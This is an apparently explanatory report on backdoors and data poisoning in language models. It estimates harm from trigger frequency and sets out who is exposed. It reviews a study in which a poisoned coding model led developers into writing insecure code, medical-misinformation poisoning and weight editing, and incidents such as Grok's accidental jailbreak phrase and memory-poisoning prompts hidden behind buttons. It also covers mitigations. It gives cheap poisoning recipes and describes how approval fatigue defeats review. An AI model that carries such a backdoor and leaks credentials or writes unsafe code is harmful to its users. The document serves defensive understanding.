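In this example with invented numbers, two backdoored models each handle a million sessions, and people catch half of the successful attacks. In one model, the trigger is a rare string that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, and the attack success rate (ASR) is 92%. That gives 10 × 0.92 × 0.5 = 4.6, or about 5 harmful sessions. In the other, the trigger is a common topic that comes up in one session in ten, and the ASR is 75%. That gives 100,000 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 37,500 harmful sessions. Most papers measure only the ASR, but here the backdoor with the lower ASR causes about 8,000 times as many harmful sessions because its trigger is much more common.

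The figure of 37,500 undetected attacks assumes that the model stays in use. If people catch half of the attacks, they also catch 37,500, and an operator who withdrew the model after the hundredth report would have missed only about 100. With the rare string, people would catch about five attacks in a million sessions, which an operator could easily dismiss as glitches. A backdoor with a common trigger is therefore most dangerous when its effects are hard to recognise, as with a slanted answer.

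Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, worries more about a coding agent that reacts to an obscure phrase than about one that writes exploitable bugs into all American software, which testers might well notice. Spies could insert the phrase into codebases they have already broken into.

An average over all sessions is a poor measure of the risk from this kind of targeting. If all ten sessions with the rare string belong to one company, the backdoor puts that company at serious risk and doesn't affect anyone else. $H$ also counts sessions without weighting them by severity, although five stolen sets of passwords could easily do more harm than thousands of mildly slanted answers.

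For a model not known to be backdoored, $H$ has to be multiplied by the probability that it is. There is no good estimate of this probability. Even if it is small, the harm could be large, because everyone who uses a model is exposed to the same backdoor. If the probability were 1 in 1,000, the expected number of harmful sessions with the common trigger would be 37.5, but the actual number would be either zero or tens of thousands.

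### Who is exposed to what

Someone using a commercial chatbot depends on the company that trained it to keep backdoors out of its weights. To insert one, an attacker would need to poison data that the company trains on or get inside the company. An attacker can more easily reach the documents the chatbot retrieves and the notes it keeps in memory. A false answer usually does less damage than a harmful command run by an agent, but the user may have no way of telling that the answer is wrong.

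A developer who uses a coding agent is at greater risk, because the agent reads files that other people wrote and runs commands on the developer's computer. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that the model then disclosed a project's credentials when the trigger appeared in OpenAI's Codex. A backdoored agent can also write insecure code, which can harm anyone who later uses the software.

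Companies that run downloaded weights are the most exposed to a tampered model. In joint guidance, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that open-weight models often come without the guardrails and monitoring that a provider runs for a closed model. New model designs also give attackers new places to hide a backdoor. By changing about 0.02% of the parameters, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted one in the built-in memory that some recent models use to recall facts. However, a company that runs downloaded weights can inspect, restrict or replace the model, whereas a chatbot user can only switch to another product.

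Patients and clients are in the weakest position. They may not know that their doctor or bank used a model, and they usually see neither the prompt nor the answer. They can supply the trigger without typing anything, for instance if the trigger is a disease named in their medical record. Catching an error depends on the professional who reads the answer, if one does.

### How developers handled poisoned suggestions

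In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied how well people catch bad output. They first surveyed 238 people, mostly computer science students, about AI coding tools. Respondents judged the tools mainly by whether the code worked, and only three mentioned security as a reason for distrust. Of those who answered a follow-up question, 91.9% were unfamiliar with poisoning attacks.

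The researchers then recruited 30 professional developers from three companies and split them into three groups of ten. The first group had a tool that wrote code from a description, the second had a tool that suggested the next piece of code as they typed, and the third had no AI tool. The developers had to encrypt social security numbers, search a student database and look up internet addresses with a system command.

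Both tools ran on CodeGen, a 6.1-billion-parameter model that the researchers had poisoned to suggest insecure code. They didn't tell the developers about the poisoning. The triggers were technical terms that a programmer would naturally use in these tasks, so the study mostly tests whether people catch the attack and provides little evidence of how often a trigger occurs.

The table shows the percentage of developers whose code had each flaw. The numbers in brackets are the percentage who got the flaw from the poisoned suggestion.

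| Flaw | No AI tool | Tool that completes code | Tool that writes code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 44 | 80 (40) | 100 (90) |
| Weak encryption method | 11 | 30 (30) | 80 (80) |
| Database open to injected commands | 90 | 80 (30) | 90 (90) |
| System open to injected commands | 20 | 50 (30) | 70 (70) |

The code-writing tool introduced a flaw in 33 of 40 cases, counting four possible flaws for each of ten developers. In four of the other seven cases, the developer hadn't used the tool's code. Developers corrected an insecure suggestion in only three cases, and one of those corrections blocked just two special characters, so an attacker could still inject commands in other ways. This group caught far fewer than the half of all attacks assumed in the invented example.

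The study has no group with a clean AI tool, so it can't separate the effect of the poisoning from the effect of using any AI tool. Clean tools also suggest insecure code. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier test in which about 40% of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot were vulnerable. A backdoor may also add little when developers already make the same mistake. In the database task, nine out of ten developers wrote vulnerable code without any AI.

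The completion tool did less damage, but its users weren't necessarily more careful. Many copied whole examples from the web, and pasting code didn't trigger the tool's suggestions. One developer had already chosen a secure encryption method, but he accepted the tool's suggestion of an insecure one while trying to fix an unrelated error.

Security experts did no better than the others. None of the eight who had an AI tool produced a secure encryption key, although some guessed the study was about security. Most said they had focused on getting the program to work in the time available. Four experts per group is too few to say much about expertise, but the result gives no reason to rely on it.

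The developers were working for $12 on tasks unrelated to their jobs, and they had no colleagues to review the code. A company would probably catch more of these flaws, because they are well known and standard code-checking software looks for them. A subtler bug would be harder to catch. The study also predates agents that write and run whole programs, and developers who use them may read much less of the code.

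### False medical facts in training data

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how false medical information in training data affects a model. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises the study, which appeared in Nature Medicine. According to TechSpot, the researchers chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation and used it to replace 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one field in copies of the Pile, a public training dataset. Models trained on these copies gave more false answers on the chosen topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

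The researchers then poisoned less of the training data. TechSpot reports that even at 0.001%, over 7% of the answers contained incorrect information. This is hard to interpret without the rate for a clean model, which the article doesn't give. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes a different result from the paper, that replacing a million of 100 billion tokens with false claims about vaccines led to a "4.8 percent increase in harmful content". The quoted sentence could mean percentage points or a relative increase. If a clean model hypothetically gave harmful answers 10% of the time, the poisoned model's rate could be 14.8% or about 10.5%.

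The attack was cheap. The million tokens came from 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate. Alber and colleagues estimate that poisoning the same share of the training data for Meta's largest Llama 2 model would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100, excluding the cost of getting the articles into the data.

They assume that the attacker needs a fixed share of the data, whereas Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to backdoor models of very different sizes. That finding may not apply to false medical claims. Clean text rarely contradicts a backdoor with a nonsense trigger, but a large dataset contains many accurate articles about vaccines, and a larger one contains more. A larger dataset might therefore protect a model from false medical claims even though it doesn't protect against a hidden trigger.

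This attack is not strictly a backdoor, because the false claims don't depend on a hidden trigger. Anyone who asks about the topic is exposed. As with backdoors, general tests didn't detect the problem. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks, and neither careful prompting nor instruction tuning removed the effect.

NYU Langone, the team's hospital system, says the researchers injected misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. This is almost certainly a mistake, because outsiders can't retrain GPT-4, and the press accounts describe altered copies of the Pile. The study is therefore not evidence that any product doctors use is poisoned. It also measured what the models wrote, and no doctor or patient acted on the answers. Alber and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language models shouldn't be used for diagnosis or treatment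 until better safeguards exist.

An attacker with access to the weights wouldn't need to poison the training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues planted false medical facts in a model by changing 1.1% of its weights (*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, 2024). A hospital that runs its own copy of an open-weight model therefore has to protect the model file from tampering as well as check where it came from.

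### Incidents outside the laboratory

No public report has confirmed that an attacker harmed users with a backdoor trained or edited into a model's weights. When Microsoft published the Lazarus weight-editing attack in November 2026, it said it hadn't seen attackers use the method. Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam told ITPro that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence", although he thought the research justified some preparation. The attacks by ProjectDiscovery and by Pillar Security and Fujitsu were also research demonstrations.

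The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that there haven't been any, because detection is unreliable and a company that found a backdoor might not disclose it. Banerjee correctly notes that nobody hears about the best sabotage operations, but that isn't evidence that any have happened.

The closest thing to a real case seems to have been an accident. Banerjee reports that xAI trained its Grok 4 model on X posts that included many jailbreaks by one well-known security researcher. A short phrase associated with him was then enough to switch off the model's safety restrictions. There is no evidence that he intended this. If Banerjee is right, a commercial model can acquire a working backdoor from public text without anyone planning it. But Grok can also search X while answering, so it may have found the jailbreaks in its search results instead of learning them in training. Either way,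 the phrase mainly helps people who want the model to misbehave, and an ordinary user is unlikely to type it.

People have also worried about the Pravda network, a group of about 150 Russian websites that has published millions of articles apparently aimed at AI web crawlers. Banerjee found no good evidence that training on these articles has changed how models behave. Chatbots do sometimes cite the sites after a web search, and in one preliminary study 5% of chatbot responses repeated disinformation. Chatbots referred to the sites almost only when answering narrow questions on which there were few reliable sources. Attacks on retrieval systems also work best on obscure questions.

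There is better evidence that companies are trying to influence the memories of AI assistants, which doesn't change the model's weights. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to make assistants remember a brand as a trusted source or recommend it first. The companies hid the prompts behind buttons for summarising a page with AI. Some of the companies were health, finance and legal businesses, so the resulting advice could matter a great deal to a user. Microsoft counted attempts, whose effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

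Ordinary malware has already reached people who use coding agents. In June 2026, Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its own GitHub repositories after hackers planted malware in them, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*. The malware was designed to steal credentials when people opened the code in tools such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* identifies it as a worm called Miasma. Microsoft restored the repositories after a review and notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded the affected files.

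The Miasma incident shows that attackers want the credentials on developers' computers. A backdoored coding agent could also steal these, and some of the same precautions work against both kinds of attack. But nothing in these reports suggests that Miasma changed a language model, so the incident is not evidence that attackers use backdoored models. The victims could have been running a clean model, in which case a scan of its weights would have found nothing.

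### Measures and who can take them

The table matches the main protective measures to the conditions for harm.

| Condition for harm | Measures | Who can take them |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a backdoor | Vetting training data, signing model files, checking signatures, comparing weights with the original | Developers, sites that host models, companies that run downloaded weights |
| The trigger occurs | Limiting which files, web pages and prompt templates the model reads | Companies and programmers who run agents |
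| The behaviour follows | Limited permissions, sandboxes, restricted network access | Companies and programmers who run agents |
| Nobody catches it | Human approval, code review, fact-checking | Companies, programmers, and professionals who use a model's answers |

A company checks a model's provenance by establishing who made it and whether anyone has changed it since. If the publisher has signed the file cryptographically, the company can confirm that its copy matches the one released. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise doing this before testing the model, because tests show only how it behaves. If a model has no signature, they recommend recording its integrity as an open risk.

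Checking a file once isn't enough, because an attacker who gets into a company's systems could replace a good model with a poisoned one. Banerjee recommends regularly comparing the deployed weights with a reference hash. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft similarly advises comparing every new checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. ITPro reports advice to scan every uploaded model and to warn people that third-party checkpoints can be unsafe. Only the sites that host the models can do this for all their users.

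A valid signature doesn't prove that a model is safe, because an attacker may have taken over the publisher's account. Neither a signature nor a comparison with the original weights can reveal whether the developer's training data was poisoned. The company that downloads the model usually can't check that data either, because most open-weight models come without it, according to researchers at the security company F5 Labs.

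Banerjee suggests that a developer with a reliable record of its training data could run all of it through the finished model and watch for bad behaviour. If the data contains the trigger, this should set off the backdoor and reveal what activates it. This check would be expensive, and the developer would need some idea of what to look for. It could also miss the attacks described earlier that keep the trigger out of the data.

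Preventing the trigger from occurring is harder. A company can stop an agent from reading unfamiliar repositories and can write its own prompt templates. These measures help against a string that an outsider has to plant, but not against a trigger that is a date, a common topic or the length of a conversation.

Whoever runs the agent decides whether to limit its permissions, run it in a sandbox and restrict its network access. These limits can work even when the trigger is unknown. A company can set them for all its staff, and individual programmers can apply them on their own computers. They could also reduce the damage from malware like Miasma, if the malicious code runs inside the sandbox too. They don't help when the harm is in output the agent is allowed to produce, such as an insecure line of code or a false medical claim.

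Human approval can miss malicious actions if people have to review too many requests. Suppose an agent asks for approval 20 times per session (again an invented figure). With the rare trigger in the example above, people would see 20 million requests in a million sessions, and about nine of them would be malicious. Someone who had safely clicked "yes" thousands of times would have little reason to read the next request closely. Microsoft's advice to ask only about the riskiest tool calls would reduce the number of requests, but a coding agent might still make too many, since running commands is most of its job.

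Automatic checks don't lose concentration as human reviewers can. Alber and colleagues built a program that compares a model's medical claims with a database of established relationships between medical terms. NYU Langone reports that it detected 91.9% of the malicious content from poisoned models. At that rate, it would miss about 81 of every 1,000 harmful answers. A hospital would also need to know how often it flags correct answers. The program needs only the model's answers, so a hospital could also use it with a closed model.

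A chatbot user can do much less. If the assistant shows its saved memories, the user can delete any that look odd. They can also open the sources it cites and check important answers against an unrelated source. A patient can ask whether a model was involved and get a second opinion, but otherwise depends on the hospital and the doctor.

The official guidance is voluntary and mostly recommends the same measures. OWASP's guide to data and model poisoning advises developers to record where their data came from, vet the suppliers and keep models away from unverified sources. NIST's taxonomy of attacks recommends that publishers of web datasets provide cryptographic hashes so that people who download the data can check it. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends tracking provenance and using digital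 signatures.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be resilient to attempts to alter their behaviour, with measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. The duty falls mainly on the company that provides the system. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Patients and loan applicants could benefit from these rules without doing anything. However, a general chatbot that a doctor consults informally, or a coding agent on a programmer's laptop, would probably not count as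 high-risk.
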